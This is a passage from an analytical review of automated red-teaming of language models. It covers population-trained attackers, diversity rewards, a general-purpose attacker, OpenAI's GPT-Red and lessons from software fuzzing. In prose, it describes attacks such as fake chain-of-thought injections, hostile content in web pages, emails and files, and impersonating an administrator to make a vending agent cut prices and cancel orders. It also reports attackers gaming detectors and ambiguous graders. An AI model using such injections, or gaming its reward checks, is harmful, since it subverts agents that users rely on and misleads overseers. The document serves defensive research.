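In the example, C contributes 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14. In the experiment, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, in units of the toxicity score. In practice, the best available reply is the best one that training finds, so exploitability will look low if every new attacker misses the same weakness.

To encourage variety, Ma and colleagues also reward a new attacker for being different. It maximises

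payoff + τ × diversity of the enlarged population,

where diversity is the sum of the distances between members, each represented by features of its output. The convergence proof requires τ to shrink towards zero, so the guarantee concerns the equilibrium and not variety. An equilibrium can even consist of a single attacker, as it would in the example just after C joined.

### How the members differed

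Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to sort the attacks of five members by topic. The table combines the tool's subcategories.

| Topic | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 43% | 49% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Hate | 22% | 4% | 43% | 52% | 27% |
| Self-harm | 25% | 18% | 12% | 28% | 45% |
| Violence | 6% | 26% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
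| Harassment | 4% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The members' attacks clearly differed in topic. Member 2 wrote about violence much more than the others, and more than half of member 4's attacks involved hate. But the members' topics overlapped a lot. On the entropy measure from the opening section, a typical member covers 3.3 effective topics, and all five together cover 3.9. Knowing which member wrote an attack provides only 0.24 bits of information about its topic. If each member had specialised in a different topic, the figure would be log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits.

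The attacks also varied in their methods. Some ended in strings of odd symbols, and some supplied the beginning of a harmful answer for the target to continue. Others asked the same question about several different people, asked many questions on one subject, or posed as a victim who needed help. Ma and colleagues report that these behaviours were absent from the training data and that different members used different ones. They give examples but no counts for each member, so it is hard to tell how much the members' strategies overlapped.

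An early version of the paper reports that the red team's semantic diversity fell somewhat as its population grew over the iterations and the attackers went deeper into single topics. The later version measures "semantic" diversity by comparing word sequences, so its results have the weaknesses of any word-overlap measure.

### Did the population help?

Ma and colleagues compared their populations with an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, and with a defender trained alone against a fixed attacker. Higher scores are better for the attacker.

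| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | The fixed defender it trained against | +10.02 |
| Trained alone | From the population | −6.90 |
| The fixed attacker | Trained alone against it | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained alone | +7.43 |

As with the robots, a model that had beaten its own opponent lost to an unfamiliar one. This is fairly good evidence that language models can overfit to a fixed opponent. It is weaker evidence that training a population helps, because the population's members also faced opponents that improved with each iteration. An ordinary co-trained pair might have gained much of the same benefit.

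Averaged over eight other open models, third-round attacks succeeded 13% of the time for the original attacker before reinforcement learning, 12% for the attacker trained alone, 14% for the member from the fifth iteration, and 32% for the member from the twelfth. Both members started from the same model, and the method gives each about the same amount of training, so the later member's advantage probably came from the opponents it had trained against. However, this comparison includes only one member from each iteration.

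These tests used members individually. Ma and colleagues note that the equilibrium mixture is designed for the worst case and that one aggressive member is often enough to break a particular target. The mixture's weights are also tuned to the defenders in the population, so a developer wanting broad coverage of a new target would have to try every member and choose new weights.

### Rewarding two attackers for diverging

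*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) describes Teamplay, which trains two attackers in tandem and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, so that they search different regions of the prompt space. In experiments with existing reinforcement learning methods, Teamplay and a companion technique made the attacks more effective and more diverse.

The difficulty is that KL divergence, like entropy, counts wording as well as strategy. For two attackers, it splits into

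KL(attacks) = KL(strategies) + average KL(wordings within a strategy).

Suppose attacker 1 uses strategy A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, attacker 2 does the reverse, and they word each strategy in the same way. The KL divergence between them is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or 2.5 bits. Now suppose both always use A and differ only in their greetings. Attacker 1 opens with one greeting 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and attacker 2 does the reverse. The divergence is now 0.98 × log₂ 99, or 6.5 bits. Rewarding divergence would therefore give the attackers more than twice as much for using different greetings as for using different strategies. KL divergence also has no upper limit, so without a cap or a small weight it could outweigh the reward for success.

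The companion technique, Defender, blocks the reward for prompts that the search has already discovered, so an attacker has to keep finding new ones to earn any reward. Despite its name, it does not train a defender in the sense used here. If it blocked only exact repeats, an attacker could restore the reward by changing one word. A looser rule would need a similarity measure, which an attacker could game.

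The two techniques could complement each other. If both attackers shared one list of discoveries, neither would earn anything for repeating the other's exploit, and their individual rewards would come close to the joint reward in the two-exploit game. The list would have to record strategies rather than texts for this to work.

### Assigning each attacker a niche

A developer can also decide in advance what each attacker should cover. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses a grid of harm types and attack styles, where one cell might be violent crime through role play. It trains several specialised attackers, rewards each for producing its assigned behaviour, and keeps a buffer organised by cell. The loop resembles evolution, repeatedly selecting parents, varying them and selecting which attackers survive.

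The paper argues that a single attacker limits coverage. It reports 27.6% better coverage of the grid than earlier methods and a 26.0% higher QD-Score, which is the sum of the quality of the best attack in each cell. But these gains are for the whole system. Assigned behaviours and an organised buffer could also help a single attacker, since an assignment in the prompt is a form of agent indication.

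A grid does avoid one problem with rewards for distance, which is that an attacker can be far from the others without covering anything new. If four attackers are placed on a line from 0 to 1, with two at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. If they are evenly spaced, it is 0.56. A reward for average distance would therefore be higher for two pairs of duplicates than for four different attackers. In a grid, the duplicates would fill only two cells, although a grid can't represent a strategy that is missing from its list.

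### What copies of one base model can add

The evidence on whether separately trained copies find different exploits is mixed. RL-Hammer settled on different strategies with different random seeds, but hypothetical framing became the leading attack family across Tava's first three runs combined. Some of those runs relied on it much more than others.

Training attackers separately therefore looks rather like drawing from a distribution over exploits, where each draw takes a full training run. Suppose a run has a 70% chance of settling on exploit A, 20% on B and 10% on C. Four runs will find 1.9 different exploits on average. There is a 24% chance that all four will settle on A and a 66% chance that none will settle on C.

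Training separate attackers makes more sense for strategies that need practice than for sampling existing ones, which an untrained model can do with much less compute. An exploit that works 5% of the time at first might work 60% of the time after training, but a shared attacker with an easier option may abandon it long before then. An attacker confined to the weaker exploit has to get better at it. A single policy could also get this practice if each prompt assigned it a strategy, as long as it learned to follow the assignment and training on one strategy did not interfere with another.

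Ma and colleagues started all their attackers from the same fine-tuned model. Using different base models might add more variety, because the attackers would behave differently from the start. Software testers sometimes combine fuzzers (programs that search for bugs automatically) of different designs for a similar reason.

The most useful measure of an extra attacker is what the others would miss without it. A researcher could train a defender on attacks from all but one of the attackers, then test the defender against the one left out. If that attacker's attacks fail, it adds little for that defender, however different its attacks look. Repeating this for each attacker would show which ones are worth keeping.

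### One attacker or several for the same compute

Training several attackers takes more compute than training one, so a fair comparison should give both approaches the same total compute. Ma and colleagues don't do this. They train each member on about 20,000 three-round dialogues, the same number they use for the attacker that works alone. But the member from the twelfth iteration depends on 11 earlier attackers and 11 defenders, so producing it takes 23 training jobs and about 460,000 dialogues, not counting the games that fill the payoff table. After 15 iterations, that table has 16 × 16 = 256 pairings.

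The extra dialogues might not have helped the attacker that trained alone, which had nearly converged against its fixed defender. But its developer could have used them for 22 more independent runs, or to train one attacker against a defender that kept learning, and the published comparison includes neither option.

Ma and colleagues reduced the storage needed for a large population of attackers by training only adapters on a common model, a form of partial parameter sharing. Each attacker still needs its own attempts against a target, and these often use most of the resources.

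The robot experiments come closer to a fair test because Vinitsky and colleagues held the total number of simulation steps constant, so each of three adversaries trained on about a third as much experience as a single one. Training against three adversaries still beat training against one on every robot, by 75% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant. Hopper's results improved up to three adversaries, then roughly declined as the number rose towards eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the later adversaries each had too little experience, but they did not confirm this. They measured the defender's robustness, not how many weaknesses the adversaries found between them.

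No study seems to have directly compared, at equal compute, a single language-model attacker with a population trained simultaneously. Active Attacks may come closest, because its restarts in effect train five separate attackers one after another. Together they covered far more than a single GFlowNet attacker with the same number of steps, but the target also changed between searches, which alone could explain the gain.

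A direct test would compare one attacker, one attacker with a strategy number in its prompt, and several separate adapters, giving each setup the same total number of attempts on the target and the same number of training updates. All three would also need the same reward for coverage, because otherwise the effect of separate parameters couldn't be distinguished from that of the reward. The test would also need to vary the number of adapters. If an attacker needs 20,000 attempts to become effective, a budget of 60,000 is enough for three specialists, but twelve would get only 5,000 attempts each and probably find no working exploit.

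## One attacker used against many targets

Most of the attackers described so far learned to break one target or a few, and a developer with a new model might have to train a new attacker. A general-purpose attacker should also work on goals and targets absent from its training, so a developer could train it once and use it on every new model. But the developer would then test, and perhaps train, every model only on the attacks that this one attacker can find.

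### An attacker that takes its goal as input

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used GRPO to train an attacker of this kind from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training. The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for scanning language models. Each garak probe is designed to cause one kind of failure, and garak's detectors check whether that failure occurred. The team used plain-English descriptions of the probes' purposes as goals, and kept the detectors for the final test on new goals. Most content-safety classifiers would not recognise some of the failures, such as a model outputting control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal.

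For each goal, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, is asked to write 100 specific examples of the goal, 20 ways of disguising a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's answer. The attacker's prompt contains the goal, one example and one disguise, so each goal can produce up to 2,000 prompts. The training set had 36,220 prompts. In the best setting, a successful attack earned 1, a failed attack earned 0, and badly formatted output earned −0.2.

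Beutel and colleagues also had a language model write a test for each goal. The new step is to withhold some goals from training and judge attacks on them with programs the attacker never trained against.

### Familiar and unfamiliar goals

The attacker that did best in validation had trained against Gemma-3-12b, a Google model. On the training goals it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of prompts. Training helped much less on new goals, where the attacker succeeded 29.35% of the time and the untrained model 20.87%.

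The two comparisons use different judges, which makes the size of the drop uncertain. On the training goals, Qwen3-235B judged the answers with questions it had written. The attacker had trained on questions from the same source, so some of the 85% may be answers that satisfy the questions without achieving the goal. The detectors have other faults. The malware detector only looks for code and misses some languages, including PowerShell. On some goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the generated prompts had drifted from what the detector looks for.

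A different attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, did better on the new goals, succeeding 37.8% of the time. Validation still favoured the attacker that generalised less well, because the validation set contained only training goals. Similarly, three passes through the data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. Anyone training a general-purpose attacker should probably set aside a second group of goals just for choosing between versions.

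### Variety from the prompt, and from a reward

Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by the average cosine similarity between successful attacks on the same goal. Training alone did not raise diversity. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones were also more varied, whereas Tava's attackers lost variety as they improved. This may be because the measure covers only successful attacks, and the prompts already ask for different examples and disguises. An attacker that succeeds with all 20 disguises will have a more varied set of successes than one that succeeds with only two, even if neither adds any ideas of its own.

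The variety in the prompts seems to have helped. The trained attackers tended to use the example and disguise they received, and their attacks were fairly elaborate. In earlier experiments, an attacker trained on one goal with a garak detector as the reward wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. When the goal was malware, it learned to ask vaguely for a script, because any code in the answer counted as a success.

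The researchers also tried a diversity reward. They collected attacks from the untrained model, then rewarded the attacker for writing attacks with low similarity to them. In one run, with Qwen3-8B as the target, this reward slightly lowered success on the training goals, raised it on the new ones, and made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In another run, which added the reward to the best settings with Gemma as the target, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

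The reward measures how far the new attacks are from the old ones, not how much they differ from each other, so an attacker could earn the full reward by switching to a single strategy that the untrained model rarely used. The attacks from the successful run did become more varied on the separate measure of similarity, but Padmakumar and colleagues could not identify any additional features when they read them.

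The researchers don't know why the other run collapsed. The size of the success reward may have contributed. The appendix on diversity gives it as 0.2 for both runs, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best settings. If 0.2 is correct, an attack that lowers its similarity to the reference set from 0.6 to 0.2 gains twice as much reward as one that succeeds. Nonsense could then receive more reward than working attacks, but this doesn't explain why only one of the two runs collapsed. The researchers gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the compute to test other weights.

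### From a browser tester to GPT-Red

OpenAI has taken the same idea much further. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system that used reinforcement learning to find exploits in OpenAI's browser agent so that the company could fix them before anyone used them. GPT-Red followed in July 2026. OpenAI had already used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the technical paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement.

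GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, and they call this the largest published safety training run of its kind.

Its training environments are mostly ordinary tasks with a place for the attacker to interfere. Each environment defines what the attacker controls and what counts as a failure.

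| Environment | What the attacker controls | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with conflicting instructions | One lower-priority message | The model breaks a higher-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret |
| Web browsing | The text of one website | The agent does what the attacker wants, such as sending out private data |
| Email and calendar | One email body or calendar description | The same |
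| Coding | Selected files or one tool result | The agent runs untrusted code, for example, or deletes a directory |
| Images | One image, or a marked region of a web page | The agent follows instructions in the image |
| Harmful requests | The user's side of the conversation | The answer comes close to a maximally harmful one |

The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it may replace. It cannot touch privileged files or change how the agent's tools work. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits.

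In the chat environments, attackers still commonly exploited ambiguous rules. For example, a system message might forbid Unicode symbols, and the attacker would ask for an answer in Chinese, which made the grading program report a violation. Attacks like this reveal a fault in the test more than a weakness in the model. OpenAI later changed the grading in these environments to remove ambiguity.

### How GPT-Red searches

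In each round of training, the system chooses an environment, a defender, a goal and a place for the attack. GPT-Red, the attacker, can then test drafts on the defender. It writes each draft to a file and receives the defender's response, feedback from judges and sometimes the probabilities the defender gave to its words. It can also write programs that try many variants at once. The system then inserts the final attack into the defender's task, lets the defender continue, and updates both models based only on that result. GPT-Red is rewarded for a valid attack that achieves its goal, while the defender is supposed to ignore the attack and finish the user's task.

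GPT-Red tests its drafts in sequence, so each attempt can depend on what happened in the earlier ones, unlike Tava's 16 parallel attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this separately with an untrained attacker. With the same number of queries to the defender, the attacker succeeded more often when it refined its drafts in sequence than when it made independent attempts, especially when the number of queries was large.

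In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the defender learned to resist one approach and the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the improvement wasn't limited to the latest opponent. This is encouraging for reusing an attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker kept its old strategies, because a single new strategy that works on every defender would produce the same result.

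### Several defenders and a claim of diversity

Wallace and colleagues list diversity as one of three aims for an attacker, alongside generalisation and validity. They want varied attacks even on the same goal in the same environment, so that developers can train against one attacker instead of many specialised ones. Attackers trained against one defender often converged on a narrow class of strategies, so the researchers added many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack.

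Adding defenders encourages variety only if no single exploit works well on all of them. Suppose exploit A works 80% of the time on defender 1 and never on defender 2, and exploit B does the reverse. An attacker that always uses A succeeds 40% of the time on average, while one that first finds out which defender it faces succeeds 80% of the time. The shared policy can identify the defender from its replies to test drafts, so those replies work as a kind of agent indication. But if a third exploit works 85% of the time on both defenders, the attacker gains nothing by telling them apart.

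GPT-Red may have found an exploit that comes close. One of its best-known attacks, which Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's ideas as its own. They report that it works reliably, in many variations, against a wide range of models. The benchmarks that OpenAI built from its attackers' output also come partly from separate training runs, one specialising in fake reasoning, another in false system instructions, and a third in short messages that exploit ambiguity. Unless the researchers deliberately steered those runs, individual attackers still tended to specialise, and some of the variety in OpenAI's collection comes from combining runs.

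The paper's main quantitative evidence that the attacks are diverse comes from a transfer test. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders, and Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. Many successful attacks did not transfer well, which the researchers interpret as evidence of diverse strategies suited to different models.

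This shows that the attacks were at least partly specific to their targets, but not that their strategies differed, since the same idea might need a different format or tone for each defender. A defender can also respond differently to the same attack on another try, so an attack that succeeded partly by luck will often fail when replayed, even against the original defender. Results on other defenders should therefore be compared with replays on the original.

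The transfer test also doesn't measure variety among attacks on one defender. The paper reports strong diversity among attacks within the same environment, based on "qualitative inspection", but gives no count of strategies, embedding distance or measure of word overlap. In the announcement, OpenAI writes that improving defenders force GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but it gives no measure of that diversity either. Tava's experiments are a reason to be careful about inferring more diverse attacks from improving defenders.

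The technical paper's appendix includes eight randomly chosen attacks. At least three contain text that imitates an assistant's reasoning, while others imitate an error message from a software tool or fields in an automation template. The attacks show some variety, with one idea recurring, but eight attacks on different tasks are far too few to estimate how common each strategy is. Labelling a few hundred attacks on the same task with a fixed list of strategies, as the Self-RedTeam paper did, would give a much better estimate.

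GPT-Red's developers also found that the attacker is highly controllable when given examples or general advice about strategy. A user could therefore ask for a rare strategy directly. This would help with coverage even if the attacker usually tried only a few strategies, provided someone knew which others to ask for.

### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

GPT-Red's most quoted result comes from OpenAI's replica of a public indirect prompt injection competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the original at the security company Gray Swan AI, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In the replica, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human attackers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

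GPT-Red's lead over the human attackers comes partly from its special training and partly from being able to test its drafts on the defender. When Wallace and colleagues asked ordinary GPT-5.5 for a single attack, without access to the defender, it did about as well as the human attackers. With access it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. The comparison between the two models with the same tools is the fairest test of GPT-Red's training.

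The competition's scenarios also specify in advance where an attack goes and what it should achieve. A person might find a new place to plant an instruction, or a kind of harm that nobody had listed, but would get no credit for either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers.

### New agents and new tasks

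Two case studies test GPT-Red on complete agents. The first targeted Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, changes prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation for testing drafts, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three objectives: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, having Vendy order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack posed as a message from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

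In the second study, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten scenarios, all new to GPT-Red. Each attacker had three independent runs. Within a run, it could choose the order of the scenarios and apply what it learned from one to the next. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked on the harder ones.

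These are good signs of transfer, because both the agents and the software that GPT-Red used to attack them were unfamiliar to it. But ten scenarios and one vending machine make a small sample. The paper doesn't name Vendy's underlying model, and the other targets were all OpenAI models, so the tests don't show how well GPT-Red would work on another developer's models.

Stored attacks may not transfer to new targets as well as the attacker that produced them. Replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. A developer testing a new target should therefore run the attacker again as well as replay its old attacks.

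### Training and testing with the same attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and later for testing it. In the announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The models did worse on indirect attacks, which matter more for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest.

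These rates are not comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the newer rates as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, so an attacker that broke every scenario but succeeded in only one attempt in 25 would have a rate of 4%. OpenAI reports that the rate per attempt, measured the same way for each model, fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

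Using the same attacker for training and testing raises a further problem. Let W be the set of a model's weaknesses and F the set that GPT-Red can find. If training removes everything in F, the weaknesses that remain are

R = W \ F,

and a second search by GPT-Red finds

R ∩ F = ∅.

The search finds nothing whether R is empty or large. If a model has ten weaknesses and GPT-Red can find seven of them, the model would get a perfect score after training but still have the other three.

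There are two reasons not to dismiss the results on this ground. GPT-Red attacks each new model afresh and adapts to its replies, so GPT-5.6 can't pass the test just by memorising old attacks. Training could also generalise beyond F. A model that learns to distrust any instruction in a web page, not just GPT-Red's particular tricks, would resist attacks that GPT-Red never found.

To test for this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of its robustness training. Across these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. This is evidence of real generalisation, but the failure rate is still far higher than one in 2,000. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) gives a similar figure for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks,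 of which more than 90% worked on GPT-5 and just under 23% on GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 improved most on fake reasoning, where it resisted 95.9% of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Both the attack class and the test came from OpenAI's own attackers, as did five of the six benchmarks the paper uses to compare the two models on direct injection. The sixth, TensorTrust, comes from an online game in which people attacked one another's models, and GPT-5.6 improved on that too.

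None of these comparisons isolates GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their robustness training, and the paper includes no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. A controlled experiment on a smaller model comes closer to isolating the effect. Defenders trained against a learning attacker gained robustness faster, and became more robust, than defenders trained against frozen attackers. But the experiment measured average robustness to direct injection, and the benchmarks the paper describes for this come mostly from OpenAI's own trained attackers.

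### Tests that did not use GPT-Red

A test with a different attacker gives better evidence about general robustness. The table groups the main results for GPT-5.6 Sol by the source of the attacks.

| Attacks | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Indirect injection | GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None succeeded |
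| OpenAI's stronger attacks on search and function calling | Not specified | Score of 0.910 |
| Indirect injection benchmark | Not GPT-Red | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, apart from one case that the grader had marked wrongly. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because people had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios. The attacks were also fixed, so nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model can overfit to the patterns in a fixed set of attacks and stay vulnerable to an attacker that adapts.

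The search and function-calling test has the same limitation. OpenAI describes it as a test of strengthened versions of known attacks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, where higher is better, but there is no score for GPT-5.5. A simpler set, which targets connected services such as email, could not show any gain because GPT-5.5 already had a perfect score.

The last row of the table casts the most doubt on GPT-Red's effect. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results that appear to come from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. On that benchmark, an attacker with up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is almost no improvement, whereas OpenAI's own tests show clear progress between the two releases.

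The tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders.

| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Other benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna had the lowest failure rate against GPT-Red and by far the highest in the other test. The differences in the first column are small and could be noise. Still, a developer who relied on GPT-Red's score would have had no warning that Luna failed the other test more than twice as often as Sol.

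The two sources roughly agree on the success rate of a single attempt on Sol, at 3.77% and 3.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that even this rate lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, the chance of at least one success grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. Fifteen independent attempts at 3.1% would succeed at least once 38% of the time, almost twice the benchmark's rate for fifteen attempts, so the successes were probably concentrated in certain scenarios.

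Anthropic has an interest in the result, and its own Opus 5 did best, with an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic may also have trained its models on scenarios closer to the benchmark's, but this seems less likely to explain why two OpenAI models scored the same. Their matching scores suggest that OpenAI's latest round of training added little protection against this particular attacker. They don't imply that OpenAI's programme has been useless, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors.

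Running the cross-attack test from *Active Attacks* between GPT-Red and an unrelated attacker would help determine whether training on GPT-Red's attacks produces general robustness. If it does, a model trained on them should resist the unrelated attacker almost as well as it resists GPT-Red.

### What GPT-Red misses, and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI does not present GPT-Red as a replacement for human testers. It told MIT Technology Review that people can still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, although the article doesn't describe any. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a conversation, which human attackers manage easily, and at attacks that use images. It has had less training on both, and on requests for harmful content, according to Wallace and colleagues, who plan to broaden its coverage.

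One way OpenAI combines human and automated testing is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and ask for all its variations. This uses the strengths of both. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's developers, describes it as extremely persistent in refining an attack once it has found one. But someone still has to invent the first attack, and any class of attack that neither GPT-Red nor a tester has found would remain untested.

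GPT-Red and researchers with no connection to OpenAI found very similar fake-reasoning attacks at about the same time. The researchers developed theirs for a red-teaming hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found its version before the researchers first described theirs, and it updated its paper to acknowledge their work. Whoever was first, keeping GPT-Red private did not keep the attack private for long, which supports OpenAI's case for looking for such attacks before release. The overlap also suggests that people can find at least some of GPT-Red's more sophisticated exploits.

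OpenAI writes in the announcement that it will continue human and third-party red-teaming, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside GPT-Red. The competition-style tests leave out those other safeguards, so their success rates overstate what a real attacker could achieve against the full product. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that human experts and external testers looked for gaps using a range of approaches. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many harmful requests, and planned to continue automated testing after release.

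OpenAI continued to use both kinds of testing for GPT-6 Astra. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports internal and external jailbreak testing and new rounds of automated red-teaming with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers", though it doesn't name GPT-Red in that passage. It describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate safety overview includes results on difficult requests from human red-teamers. These claims concern jailbreaks and harmful requests, so they don't resolve the disagreement over indirect prompt injection.

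OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, because it wants to keep the model's abilities away from hostile users. This is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from measuring how varied the model's attacks are or running it against other developers' models. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the self-play results looked very promising and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. OpenAI could help show this by publishing a breakdown of GPT-Red's attacks by strategy and environment, without releasing the attacks themselves.

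## Many copies of one bug finder, the evidence from software fuzzing

A developer with one good attacker can run as many copies of it as the budget allows. Software testers have long been able to do the same with bug finders, and they have directly compared this with running a mix of different ones. Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs until one makes it fail. Most modern fuzzers track which parts of the program's code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter them to make more. Böhme and Cadar explain in *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (2020) that this feedback gradually takes a fuzzer deeper into the code, while added checks called sanitizers expose errors. By 2020, Google was fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser.

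### What another copy adds

Suppose one run of an attacker finds exploit i with probability p_i. Then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^N, and the average number of distinct exploits they find is

Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

If each run has a 10% chance of finding each of ten exploits, 20 runs find 8.8 of them on average. If the chance is 91% for one exploit and 1% for each of the other nine, 20 runs find only 2.6 on average, and it takes about 200 runs to reach 8.8. A single run finds one exploit on average in both cases, so the single-run average doesn't reveal this difference. Running more copies doesn't help with an exploit that each run has no chance of finding.

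A mixed team can do much better, even if every member is narrow. Suppose there are ten kinds of attacker, and each kind finds a different one of ten exploits in 91% of its runs and each of the other nine in 1%. Two runs of each kind also make 20 runs, and together they find 9.9 of the ten exploits on average. This is the best case, since real attackers often concentrate on the same exploits.

### The cost of the next bug

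In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how quickly the returns from extra machines shrink. They tested 294 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer, a popular fuzzer, for six hours on 263 open-source programs and on 25 programs from a Google benchmark, each with a known vulnerability. They ran AFL, another popular fuzzer, for several days on five other programs and for 90 days on a sixth.

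Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling time. If one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would find it after one minute. This treats many machines as a single fast one that loses no time to coordination, so the estimates are optimistic.

Even so, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of bugs as the one before. Finding steadily more bugs in the same time therefore takes exponentially more machines. For known vulnerabilities, a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 97% of the variation. Code coverage mostly followed the same pattern or a worse one. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The XML library libxml2 was an exception. Its coverage rose suddenly partway through and then settled into a second straight line.

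Böhme and Falk also report that finding the same bugs again takes little time with more machines. With 512 machines, crashes that took one machine almost six hours would take less than a minute. However, this follows from dividing all the times by 512, so it isn't independent evidence about fuzzing.

Their explanation uses the formula above, where p_i is the probability that a single input triggers bug i. A few bugs are common and a great many are rare. If each bug is half as likely as the one before, doubling the number of inputs adds about one bug. In their simulations, 1,000 bugs with widely spread probabilities produced the straight line, but a single bug did not. The simulations assume fixed probabilities, which is unrealistic for fuzzers that build on earlier finds, so Böhme and Falk present them as an explanation, not a proof.

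They also give the example of a company that goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five new bugs. By their law, an intruder with 5 million machines would find another 5/log₂ 100, or about 0.75, on average. (The paper puts the chance of a new find at about 15%, which seems to leave out the factor of five.) This is some comfort to the company, but only against an intruder who uses the same fuzzer, because bugs that are extremely rare for one fuzzer may be common for another.

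Attackers trained on success may have a similarly steep distribution. In the earlier KL-penalty example with β = 0.1, a strategy with a success rate ten percentage points lower was about 2.7 times rarer. If each new strategy's success rate is ten points below the last, each takes about 2.7 times as many attempts to appear as the one before.

### Mixed teams on the same hardware

Different fuzzers are likely to complement each other. *Fuzzing: On Benchmarking Outcome as a Function of Benchmark Properties* (2022) cites a test of 11 fuzzers on 23 programs in which most had nearly the same average rank, although individual programs often have a clear winner.

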